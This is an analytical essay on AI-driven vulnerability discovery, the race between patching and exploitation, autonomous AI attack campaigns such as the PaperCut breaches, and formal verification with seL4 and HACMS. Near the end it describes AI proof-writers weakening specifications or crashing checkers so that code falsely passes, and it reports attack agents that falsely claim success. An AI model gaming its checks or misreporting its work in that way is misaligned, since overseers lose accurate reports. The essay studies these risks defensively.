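Teams in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the award ceremony, gives the total planted as 70, which puts the share found at 77%. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the total to 63. With that correction, the teams found 86% of the flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier.

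Finding 86% is impressive, but it may not be enough to stop an attacker. None of the seven systems found the other nine flaws, and at the same rate a program with a thousand flaws of similar difficulty would be left with about 140. The planted flaws were probably easier to find than many natural ones. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers made most of them by hand, modelled on past flaws. It also reports that under laboratory conditions an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes, found 34 of the 63 without any AI. The fuzzer did much better on C programs (30 of 40) than on Java programs (4 of 23), where inputs have to make more sense to reach the faulty code.

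The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Maintainers had discovered and patched one of these at about the same time, a rediscovery rate of one in eighteen, though the sample is very small. Nobody can tell what share of the real flaws these 18 represent.

The competition also provides some evidence on Socher's cost c. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple patching agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Each agent correctly patched about half of the flaws. The model fees for both agents came to about $341, but checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. The models were from early 2025, and newer ones would no doubt patch more flaws, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust the patches.

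### Firefox after the April fixes

Since then, AI developers and software makers have run much larger searches on real code. eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. The most detail is available for Firefox, Mozilla's web browser.

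Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026, announced fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla had earlier fixed 22 with the help of an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox's security fixes totaled 258 in all of 2025 and 423 in April 2026 alone, according to monthly figures that Willison transcribed from a Mozilla chart.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a search in which each AI agent gets its own virtual machine and one file of source code. The agent is told, roughly, that this part of the code contains a bug, and that it should find the bug and build a test that triggers it. The test matters because earlier AI bug reports looked plausible but were often wrong, which took up a lot of maintainers' time. For memory errors, a checking tool shows whether the test triggered one, and if it didn't,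 the agent keeps working. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), a Mozilla engineer said that fewer than 15 false reports had got through.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. One of the bugs it describes had been in the code for fifteen years and another for twenty, despite years of fuzzing and expert review. An attacker with the same model and a few weeks' head start would have had a very large supply of flaws.

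A single high-severity bug in Firefox usually isn't enough to take over a computer. Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a process with very few rights, so an attacker typically needs one flaw to take control of that process and another to get out of it. Needing both makes removing flaws more effective. If Mozilla's fixes cut the attacker's expected finds of each kind by 90%, the expected number of usable pairs falls by 99%. In other software, a single flaw may be more useful to an attacker. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Cyber model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and developed 948 working exploits that raise the attacker's privileges, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

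One change to Firefox also removed a whole class of attacks. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by altering shared objects, called prototypes, in the browser's privileged process. Mozilla's engineers stopped fixing these bugs one by one and froze the prototypes by default. Mozilla later saw in its logs that the AI agents had tried this route many times and failed.

Mozilla concluded from the April search that "the defects are finite". Attackers used to benefit from bugs that machines could not find, because they could spend months of expert work finding a single one. In Mozilla's experience, Mythos Preview finds every category of flaw that people can find, and it hasn't found any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla doesn't expect future models to uncover entirely new kinds of flaw, because people design browsers in separate parts that they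 can reason about.

However, a finite number of flaws can still be large, as Anderson's million bugs were. The fact that an expert could have found a twenty-year-old bug is also weak evidence about how many similar bugs remain, since no expert had reported it in those twenty years. Mozilla was more cautious in its own account in May and said it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

Researchers have kept reporting high-severity flaws since then. Mozilla's July advisory for Firefox 153 credited several to outside researchers (Mozilla, 2026), and its August advisory for Firefox 154 included some from an OpenAI researcher (Mozilla, 2026). In October, Firefox 159 fixed 167 more. The TecStudio headline *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits all of them to OpenAI's AI, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributed 81 to GPT-6 Cyber, so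 many of the others probably came from elsewhere.

These numbers are a poor basis for estimating how many flaws are left. Biologists estimate fish populations from how quickly repeated catches shrink. By the same method, finding 271 flaws and then 81 would mean that each search caught about 70% of the flaws present, so the original stock would be about 387, with about 35 remaining. This assumes two equally good searches of the same code, but GPT-6 Cyber is a later model, the code had changed by the time it searched, and nobody has said whether the two searches were equally thorough. Firefox 159 alone contained at least 86 fixes beyond OpenAI's 81, which makes a remaining stock of 35 hard to believe.

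The results from successive models are more informative. Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox, Mythos Preview led to 271, and GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more flaws. When a model stops finding flaws, it may therefore have reached only its own limits. Anyone who had run GPT-6 Cyber just after the April fixes could have found up to 81 flaws unknown to Mozilla. For now, a defender who has fixed everything the current model can find is safe mainly from attackers with the same model or a weaker one. A better test of whether the supply is running out would be to run the same model repeatedly on unchanged code and see whether it finds less each time.

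Fixing the flaws takes up much of the Firefox team's time. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort that ended in the April releases. By November, the team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. Google fixed a record 429 flaws in its Chrome browser in June. Firefox's head, Ajit Varma, thinks AI is advancing at a pace that lets engineers fix flaws before criminals use them. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warns that the large number of flaws AI is finding could lead to more outages if companies handle it badly.

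### Code that AI writes

These searches mostly cover existing code, but AI also writes new code, and if it adds flaws faster than search removes them, the supply won't run out. Mozilla raises this risk in a footnote, saying that if developers hand more of their work to AI, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla therefore wants to keep critical software, such as browsers and operating systems, understandable to people. It gives no measurements of how quickly AI-written code adds flaws, and the Firefox counts don't show this rate because they combine bugs from last month with bugs from twenty years ago.

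The number of flaws open at any time is roughly the number added each year multiplied by the average number of years before someone removes a flaw, so both would have to be measured. If AI triples the amount of new code and the number of flaws per line stays the same, the number of open flaws still falls as long as defenders find and fix them more than three times as fast as before. AI-written code could also contain fewer flaws per line.

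Defenders have an advantage with new code because they can search it for flaws before anyone else sees it. Mozilla plans to have its AI system scan each change as it enters the Firefox code. This head start is short because Firefox is open source, so attackers can read the change almost immediately. A company that keeps its source code private can search its code for as long as it likes before release.

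Much of the world's software has no team like Mozilla's, which also had free use of advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A small open-source library may have one volunteer maintainer and be used in thousands of products. AI can search that library as easily as it searches Firefox, but the volunteer still has to read the reports and fix the flaws.

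## The race between exploiting a flaw and patching it

When a volunteer fixes a flaw in a small library, the patch protects only the machines where somebody has installed it. But the patch is public from the moment of release, as the computer scientist Craig Costello notes in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, so attackers can read it and see where the flaw was.

### What a patch gives away

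A patch may change a few of a program's several million lines. Anyone who has both versions can compare them, and the differences show where the old one was weak. In the distributor's login gateway, the new version would add a check on the length of each request. The maker can't avoid revealing the flaw, because customers and attackers receive the same file.

The maker also publishes an advisory that describes the problem and lists the affected versions, so customers can tell whether they need to act. The advisory usually leaves out any working exploit, which used to delay most attackers. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, many attacks began only after a researcher published a demonstration exploit. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, says in Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay* that most of the exploitation Amazon used to see also followed such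 a publication.

Language models have shortened this delay. *Uplifted Attackers* describes a researcher who exploited a flaw in a library for the Erlang programming language by asking GPT-4 to analyse the patches and write the exploit. One of the paper's two authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the code's change history. These are two people's experiences, not a measured success rate, but both models date from 2024 or earlier.

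A patch can also lead attackers to similar flaws in the same software. In 2025, days after Microsoft announced a patch for its file-sharing software SharePoint, Chinese state hackers began exploiting a similar flaw that was still unpatched.

### How many machines are still open

Suppose that an unpatched machine has the same chance of getting the patch on any given day, however long it has already waited, and that the average wait is 30 days. Installation times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of machines still open t days after the patch comes out is

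exp(−t/30)

The table shows this share when an attacker first has a working exploit. The last column gives the average installation time that would have cut the share to 5%.

| Exploit works after | Share still open | Average installation time needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% | 10 days |
| 4 days | 88% | 32 hours |
| 4 hours | over 99% | 80 minutes |

Attackers gain a lot when the time needed to exploit a flaw falls from 30 days to four. They gain much less when it falls from four days to four hours, because nearly every machine is still unpatched after four days. But that second drop leaves a defender who wants to patch first with only 1/24 of the time.

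An attacker who can only work through the open machines slowly is limited by how long they stay open after the exploit works. Averaged over all machines, this is 30 × exp(−t/30) days, or about 11 days for an exploit that takes 30 days and almost 30 days for one that takes four hours. If owners cut their average installation time from 30 days to three, the average falls below three days even with a four-hour exploit. Fast patching therefore helps considerably against slow attackers, even when the exploit is ready before most machines are patched.

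The 30-day average is an assumption. *Uplifted Attackers* cites a British government finding that 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The model has a similar share of machines, 37%, patched by then, though businesses don't always follow their policies. People patch faster when they are alarmed. In December 2025, attackers began using a flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites, within hours of its disclosure. According to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025), the number of vulnerable internet addresses fell from 77,664 to 28,964 in two days. That matches an average wait of about two days, though some owners may have disconnected their machines instead of patching them.

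The model also leaves out machines that never get the patch because the maker has gone out of business or the owner has forgotten them. If these make up a tenth of the total, the share still unpatched never falls below 10%. Another limitation is that the model tracks the share of all machines that are unpatched, while an intruder needs only one such machine to get into a company. In the model, 10% of machines are still unpatched after 68 days, but a company with ten affected servers, each patched at an independent time, has only about a one in three chance of having patched all ten by then.

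Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Many unpatched machines sit behind a firewall where the attacker can't reach them, and an exploit that works on one machine may fail on another. But the model counts time only from the release of the patch, so it underestimates the danger from an attacker who knew of the flaw earlier, when every machine was unpatched.

### PaperCut

The security company GreyNoise, which runs decoy machines to study attackers, followed one such race. On 27 August 2026, PaperCut, which makes software that organizations use to manage and charge for printing, published an advisory on two flaws. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, an attacker who probably speaks Russian set up an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and the versions of the software from before and after the patch. The attacker used AI to compare the two versions, develop exploits and build a private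 network to test them on. At 18:39, just under four hours after starting, the attacker broke into a real system in Australia.

The next morning hundreds of AI agents began attacking a longer list of targets. They ran on a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents. They got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the evening of 2 September the campaign had compromised at least 440 installations at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries.

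The attacker became a domain administrator, with control over the accounts of the whole network, at only 12 of these organizations. Some of the 12 had still not fixed flaws that dated from 2021. GreyNoise explains that the attacker did not follow up on every victim straight away, so 12 out of 395 is not the agents' success rate. Where the agents gained this control, they took between five and 144 minutes.

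The four hours began when the attacker started work, and the attacker breached the first victim four days after the advisory. In the model, an attacker who started on the day of the advisory would have found over 99% of machines vulnerable instead of 88%, so the delay made little difference to this attacker. Other attackers had been quicker, and Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports that PaperCut confirmed in late August that the flaws were being exploited, and released emergency patches. We can't test the model against this campaign without counts of all PaperCut installations and of those still unpatched on 31 August.

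### Attempts and working exploits

Attackers rushed to exploit the PHP flaws after their disclosure on 21 October 2026, but Moses reports that one of Amazon's decoys had already recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patch. The security firm Calif had told PHP's maintainers about the problem on 11 August, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*, so the flaws had been kept secret for more than two months by the time of that attempt. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them, and Xataka notes that there is no proof that AI played a part.

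The attempt Amazon found was on a decoy, and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* says it was unclear whether the attempts before the patch would have worked on real systems. Even the millions of attempts that followed led to few, if any, confirmed breaches. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* says the security company Sophos reported a successful breach and then withdrew the report.

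One reason may be a memory protection that moves a program's code to a random place each time it runs. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* quotes Yotam Perkal, a security researcher, as saying most of the public exploits could not reliably get past it. But ConsumerAffairs reports that another company, VulnCheck, built an exploit that works against several PHP releases with such a protection switched on. The model measures the time until somebody has a working exploit, and the number of attempts is a poor guide to when that happens.

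The flaws also became urgent without any change to the code. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, some of the underlying weaknesses had been known since 2024 but looked too complex to exploit until researchers tried again with AI in 2026. Software makers have put off fixing many bugs for the same reason, and better models could make some of them practical to exploit.

In September 2026, Google's threat researchers had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November they described one that uses patches to develop exploits. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that they found a group of AI agents called exploit_agent running on a server that its operator had left exposed. The agents compare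 popular web applications before and after a patch, look for the flaw, write an exploit and launch it, without a person approving the steps. The server also held data stolen from victims.

NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not establish that the agents stole the data. Google also did not give a number of victims, and a note in the system's settings called it a pilot. The finding shows that someone has automated the whole sequence and connected it to real targets, but not how often it works.

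A separate Google analysis from September, which Help Net Security also cites, counts 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. One month is too short to establish a trend, but if the number stays that high, more attacks will begin before a patch is available.

### Organizations that install fixes late

*Uplifted Attackers* argues that AI-enabled attacks will do the most harm to what it calls trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. When skilled labour was scarce, a company with weak security could reasonably expect that nobody would bother to attack it, but AI can now supply that labour. AI also produces exploits sooner, so a company that catches up with today's best practice may still patch too slowly.

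The paper's main cases predate AI attackers. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware caused more than $4 billion in losses, two months after Microsoft released a patch that would have stopped it. That year the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in March and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application 68 days after the flaw was announced, stayed for 76 days and took the records of about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automated patching and a proper inventory. Equifax had money and a security team, so small budgets aren't the only cause of late patching.

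Evidence from 2026 supports the claim about labour. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports an estimate by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks that one person or a small team attacked 19 organizations within two weeks and breached 10. The AI mostly used old flaws and weak passwords, and it increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication. Large campaigns of this kind can cost a few hundred dollars, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, though the agents still fail and sometimes falsely report success.

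The PaperCut campaign also fits the argument, but it is better evidence that ordinary good practice has become too slow than that attackers now target organizations that patch late. Schools and other educational institutions made up 204 of the 440 victims, which GreyNoise attributes to who buys PaperCut, not to the attacker's choice. These institutions had not necessarily been slow to patch. A school that installs every update within two weeks does better than most British businesses, but it could still have been vulnerable on the fourth day.

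### Faster patches and other protection

The security writer Bruce Schneier is more hopeful in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026). Large organizations delay patches to test them first, because an update may break something. Schneier thinks the advantage would shift to the defender if AI wrote more reliable patches and tested them on a copy of the customer's system.

*Uplifted Attackers* replies that writing patches seldom delays defenders. Google's Project Zero team gives software makers a deadline, normally 90 days, to fix the flaws it reports, and they met it for 96.9% of those flaws. The argument is reasonable for flaws that stay secret, but the PHP flaws took 71 days from report to patch and an outsider was trying to exploit them by day 67, so writing the patches faster would have helped.

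For most companies, testing patches matters more, and there is little evidence that AI can do it well. Schneier considers it unknown how quickly flaws can be reliably patched. AI systems patched 68% of the planted flaws in DARPA's contest, but they did so in a laboratory, where a bad patch could not stop anyone's work.

Schneier also imagines a self-healing network, in which AI agents continuously scan an organization's software and repair each flaw as they find it. If it worked, nobody would have to wait for the maker or the administrator, and the 30 days in the model might become hours. But customers often have no legal right to alter the software they use, some old devices can't take a patch, and an attacker might manipulate the repairing agents. He presents the idea as the truly optimistic case and gives no example of a network that works this way. He also wants the agents to share their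 discoveries, but this would again publish each fix, which is safe only if other networks install it about as quickly as an attacker can read it.

Makers can instead tell some defenders before they tell the public. The Vanguard USA reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had rules against the PHP exploits running about nine hours before disclosure, even for customers who pay nothing. The rules protected sites whose owners had not yet heard of the flaws, but they came about three hours after the first of that day's attempts on Amazon's decoys. Each person who receives an early warning also adds to the risk of a leak. Details of the PHP flaws began to leak the day before the planned release, and the software company Chainguard published files containing the fix several hours too soon.

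An organization can also protect a machine without patching it, by blocking the attack or disconnecting the machine. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* argues for deciding on such restrictions in advance, so that they can be applied without a meeting when a warning arrives. During the PHP crisis, the European Union's computer emergency team told organizations that could not update at once to isolate their applications from the public internet, according to Infobae's *Amazon detectó intentos de explotación de PHP2Shell días antes* (2026). Britain took 32 government services offline, and several other European states suspended some of theirs. Few sites seem to have been harmed, but since most of the exploits didn't work, nobody can say how much the shutdowns helped.

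The PaperCut case provides a little direct evidence. GreyNoise saw Cloudflare's firewall stop the attacker at one target, though the attacker used the same agents that got into hundreds of others.

Cutting a machine off is itself disruptive. The distributor's administrator put off the patch because installing it would disconnect everyone who works from home, and isolating the gateway until the weekend would have disconnected them for longer. Isolation disrupts much less when outsiders never needed to reach the machine. This is true of most print servers, and one that had never been open to the internet would not have appeared on the attacker's list.

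## Formal verification and what a proof leaves out

Formal verification can show that a program is free of certain mistakes, whereas searching for flaws, patching them and isolating machines all deal with mistakes that are already there. It is a mathematical proof, which a machine checks, that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. If the proof is sound and its assumptions hold, no attacker, however intelligent, can make the program violate its specification.

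### A program that guards the payroll

Suppose the distributor of laboratory supplies keeps its files on a server, and each file has an owner and a list of readers. Before the server hands over a file, it runs this function:

```
may_read(user, file):
    if user is file.owner:        return yes
    if user is in file.readers:   return yes
    return no
```

The specification has three clauses, which apply to every user and every file:

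1. If the user owns the file, the answer is yes.
2. If the user is on the file's list of readers, the answer is yes.
3. Otherwise, the answer is no.

The proof considers three cases. If the user owns the file, the first line returns yes. If the user doesn't own the file but is on the list, the second line returns yes. If neither is true, the last line returns no. Each answer is the one the specification requires, and every combination of a user and a file falls under one of these cases, so the function meets the specification on every input.

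Testing can't establish this in practice, because 400 employees and 100,000 files make 40 million combinations, and each new employee adds another 100,000. The proof also covers future employees.

Now delete clause 3 from the specification and replace the function with a shorter one:

```
may_read(user, file):
    return yes
```

This function also meets its shortened specification, because it always returns yes, including for owners and everyone on the list. The proof is correct, but all 400 employees can read the payroll because the specification doesn't require the function to deny anyone access.

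A careful reviewer would notice the missing third clause, but the original specification has a gap too. If the company dismissed an employee yesterday and nobody has taken her off the list of readers, clause 2 requires the server to give her the payroll. Somebody has to think of dismissed employees before anyone can prove that the server refuses them.

### From the specification to the running program

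The specification includes a list of readers, but a real server has to store that list in memory and search it, perhaps while another part of the program is changing it. A proof about real code therefore has to connect a short abstract description to a long detailed one. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, call this connection refinement. The detailed version refines the abstract one if everything the detailed version can do matches something the abstract version allows.

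Refinement saves work because many properties proved about the short description also hold for the long program. But the refinement proof is laborious, mainly because of invariants, which are statements that must stay true the whole time the program runs. For example, a program may store a list as a chain in which each item points to the next and previous items. The invariant is that these pointers agree. The proof must show that every operation in the program preserves this invariant, including operations unrelated to the list.

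### seL4

Klein and colleagues were writing about seL4, the best-known verified operating system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with the processor's full privileges, so nothing protects the rest of the machine from a mistake in it. As a microkernel, seL4 reduces this danger by keeping the privileged part very small. Even device drivers run as ordinary programs, and a program can use a resource only if it holds a capability for it, which is a permission the kernel tracks.

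Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that verified the seL4 kernel, says the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof took 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages, and by 2014 the proofs and specifications together had grown to 480,000 lines.

The central proof, finished in 2009, shows that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. The code therefore has no buffer overflows, the kind of mistake that let the attackers into the distributor's login gateway. The researchers later proved that seL4 enforces integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (a program can't learn another program's data without permission). They also proved that the machine code matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

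Writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, of which nine went into general tools that others can reuse. Klein and colleagues put the total at $362 per line of code, and estimate that a team doing the same for a new kernel would pay $127 per line. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to a lower standard. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle either. A verified kernel project in the 1970s made its kernel about ten times slower, but seL4 is nearly as fast as the fastest kernels in its family.

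Unlike the cost of most defenses, the cost of a proof doesn't rise with the attacker's budget, though the proof has to be kept up to date. At $362 a line, seL4 cost about $3.15 million. If no one could build such a kernel for less, the offense-defense balance, measured as the defender's cost divided by the attacker's budget, would be 315 against an attacker with $10,000 and about 0.003 against one with $1 billion. These figures apply only to the goal of making the kernel violate its specification.

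Work on the proof also exposed mistakes. Student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects before verification of the C code began in earnest, and the verification uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. An earlier stage, which compared the specification with a detailed design, led to about 500 changes, about half of them because of bugs in the design or its algorithms.

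The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. This is the developers' own count, but they also cite an independent test of another verified program, the C compiler CompCert. Researchers used about six years of processor time to test it on randomly generated programs, and it was the only compiler they tested that never produced wrong code. The seL4 project has found small defects of every kind in the system's unverified parts, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware.

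### What seL4's proofs take for granted

A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes to work without proving it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the trusted base for the seL4 kernel. The main items are below.

| Assumed to work | Why the proof depends on it |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) | It runs whenever a program enters or leaves the kernel |
| Management of caches and address translation | A mistake could make the processor use outdated data |
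| About 1,200 lines of start-up code | The proof begins once the kernel is loaded and in a correct state |
| The processor and memory | A physical fault could change a value that the proof treats as fixed |
| Devices that write directly to memory | A misbehaving device could overwrite the kernel |

The researchers also have to trust the program that checks the proof. This is the least worrying assumption, because only a small part of the checker matters for soundness and a separate program can check its work. The seL4 project advises people with concerns about the proof to worry about the items in the table instead.

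The last item in the table is important for a machine on a network, because a network card often writes incoming data straight into memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could make the card overwrite the kernel, so the project says that drivers for such devices must be verified too. The physical items also matter, because an attacker who can deliberately cause memory faults can break an assumption without finding a mistake in any program.

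The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass. The project acknowledges that this is false. The model covers the places where the kernel stores data, but not timing. Suppose a program checks a password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. A guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker with a precise clock can work out the password letter by letter. A specification that describes only the program's answers can't rule this out, because the answers are all correct.

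Researchers can extend a proof to cover timing, but they need a model of how long hardware operations take, and hardware manuals often leave out those times. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists protection against timing channels as work in progress, along with a proof for processors with several cores, which most current computers have.

A company could therefore install seL4 and get a version that no proof covers. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns about this and adds that building on a verified version of seL4 doesn't make the whole system verified, because the system's design and start-up also matter. Andronick also warns that a verified system can still have bugs, because the proofs rely on assumptions and have a limited scope.

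### DARPA's attack teams

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which held its final demonstration in April 2017, tested how much verification helps in practice. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the program's managers, describes how professional attackers tried to break into vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the software. The attackers had the source code and all the design documents, but they could not touch the vehicles, and attacks on hardware were out of scope.

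In the first round, the attack team had six weeks and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code, much of it written in a new language that prevents memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or comes from someone without the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. These proofs are less demanding than seL4's, since they don't show that the software flies the quadcopter correctly. The attack team spent another six weeks trying to break into the new version and failed.

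Some of this improvement had little to do with proof. The original quadcopter had no security, so any competent redesign that checked who was sending commands would have stopped the first attack. DARPA's *HACMS* offers a better comparison in Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Boeing's engineers believed it was immune to cyberattack, but the attack team quickly got into its computers and from there into the flight controls. After the researchers rebuilt the software, the attack team tried for six weeks and failed.

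DARPA then let the attackers start from inside the part of the system that ran the camera. A verified microkernel separated this part from the others, and the attackers could not break out of this part or disrupt anything else. The result was the same when DARPA repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board.

The camera test is the most relevant to company networks, where attackers often break into an unimportant system and move on from there. If the distributor's login gateway had run its faulty program in a sealed compartment like the camera's, the attackers could still have exploited the overflow, but they could not have gone further unless the compartment held something they could use elsewhere, such as a valid password for the payroll server.

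However, a helicopter is much easier to specify than a company. The helicopter accepts a small set of commands from a few people, while the distributor's staff have to open documents from strangers. The attackers were also human and had six weeks, and the results were reported by DARPA, which ran the program. DARPA says that nobody has hacked the system since, including in a public challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON, but it doesn't say how many people have tried.

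### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. In each, several servers have to keep copies of the same data consistent when messages get lost or a server crashes. The methods for doing this are notoriously hard to program correctly.

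The researchers searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified implementation of those difficult methods. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that run the proofs.

The bugs in the connecting code had the most direct effects, and several could crash a server. In Verdi, a user could hide a second command inside the text of the first, and the unverified code that split up messages would pass both to the verified part. The verified part then correctly processed input it should never have received. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs of this kind.

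One of the specification bugs resembles the payroll function without its third clause. Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice, which could make a bank repeat a payment, so servers normally number requests and ignore repeats. IronFleet ignored repeats, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because the property they had set out to prove, as they understood it, didn't include ignoring repeats. A user who understood the property differently could have assumed the proof covered repeats and built an unsafe program, even though the proof was correct.

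One bug was in a tool that checked programs' proofs before compiling them. If the proof software crashed, the tool reported success, even for a program whose specification was plainly false. Another bug, a mismatch between software libraries, made the proof software crash, so together the two could lead a developer to believe that any program was correct.

Sixteen bugs in three prototypes can't show how common such bugs are, and Fonseca and colleagues left the operating system, the hardware and the core of the proof software out of the study. But knowing where the bugs were helps both sides, because an attacker's or a defender's AI can skip the verified code and search the code around it. The connecting code is typically only a few hundred lines, so finding nearly all its flaws is much more feasible than it would be in a browser's millions of lines. The researchers built a set of automatic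 tests that catches 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Large programs and frequent changes

The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code. Verifying a replacement of that size would cost about $14.5 billion at seL4's $362 per line, or about $5 billion at the $127 per line that Klein and colleagues expect for a repeat of the project. Large technology companies could afford either sum, but the real cost would probably be higher because each new feature can bring new invariants, and the proof has to show that the old code preserves them too. If every part of a program could affect every invariant, doubling the program's size would roughly quadruple the work.

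Good design can keep a system's parts separate, but separating them is difficult once the system exists. Klein and colleagues mention a project that set out to verify Hyper-V, a Microsoft product that runs several operating systems on one machine. The project's researchers eventually gave up on that proof and demonstrated some of their techniques on a small, simplified substitute.

Changing verified code requires further proof work. Klein and colleagues report that a small optimization took a day to write and two or three days to verify. A simple new system call, a request that programs can make to the kernel, took a day to write and about a week to verify. A change that affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants took about a person-year.

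These delays could be dangerous, because an attacker can turn a patch into a break-in within four hours, as in the PaperCut campaign. The makers of a verified program might have to release an urgent change first and repair the proof later. But they would have fewer urgent changes to make because, as Klein and colleagues note, developers no longer have to fix implementation bugs in verified code. Attackers therefore have no patches for such bugs to study. The remaining urgent changes would mainly address problems in the specification, the hardware or the unverified code.

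### When AI writes the proofs

AI could do much of this work. Proofs are well suited to language models because a small, reliable program can check each attempt. A proof that passes the checker needs no human review, unlike the AI-written patches that Zhang and colleagues had to check by hand. It therefore doesn't matter if the model fails a thousand times first or if nobody can follow its reasoning.

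The seL4 figures give a rough idea of the possible savings. If the general tools already existed and AI wrote every proof for free, the remaining work would be 2.2 person-years for the kernel and half a person-year for the specifications. That is 12% of the original effort, or about $43 per line at the same rates. A replacement for Linux would then cost about $1.7 billion, excluding computing, again assuming costs rise in proportion to size. AI would also reduce the cost of updates. The seL4 team already has a system that automatically shows which parts of the proof a change has broken, and repairing each part is a well-defined task for a model.

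Making proofs easier to produce could also help with some of the trusted base. According to the seL4 project, researchers could in principle verify the assembly code, start-up code and cache management, and the remaining difficulty is combining this work into one framework. More labor would help with that, but it would help less with timing or physical faults, because someone first has to measure how real hardware behaves. The final assumptions about the physical world can't be proved at all.

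AI also makes the proof tools more important. A model whose only task is to get a program past the checker may weaken the specification, or crash a tool that then reports success, because that is easier than writing a correct program. Before language models could write such code, Fonseca and colleagues noted that bugs in these tools matter more if the programmer is an adversary. Developers can reduce the risk by not letting the model change the specification and by checking its proofs with a second, independent program.

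Deciding what to prove is harder to automate. Writing seL4's main specification took only four person-months, but seL4 has a narrow job and just six system calls. A payroll system has to follow tax law, company policy and any agreements between the finance director and the auditors. An AI can write these requirements in formal language, but someone who knows the company still has to judge whether the result is what the company wants.

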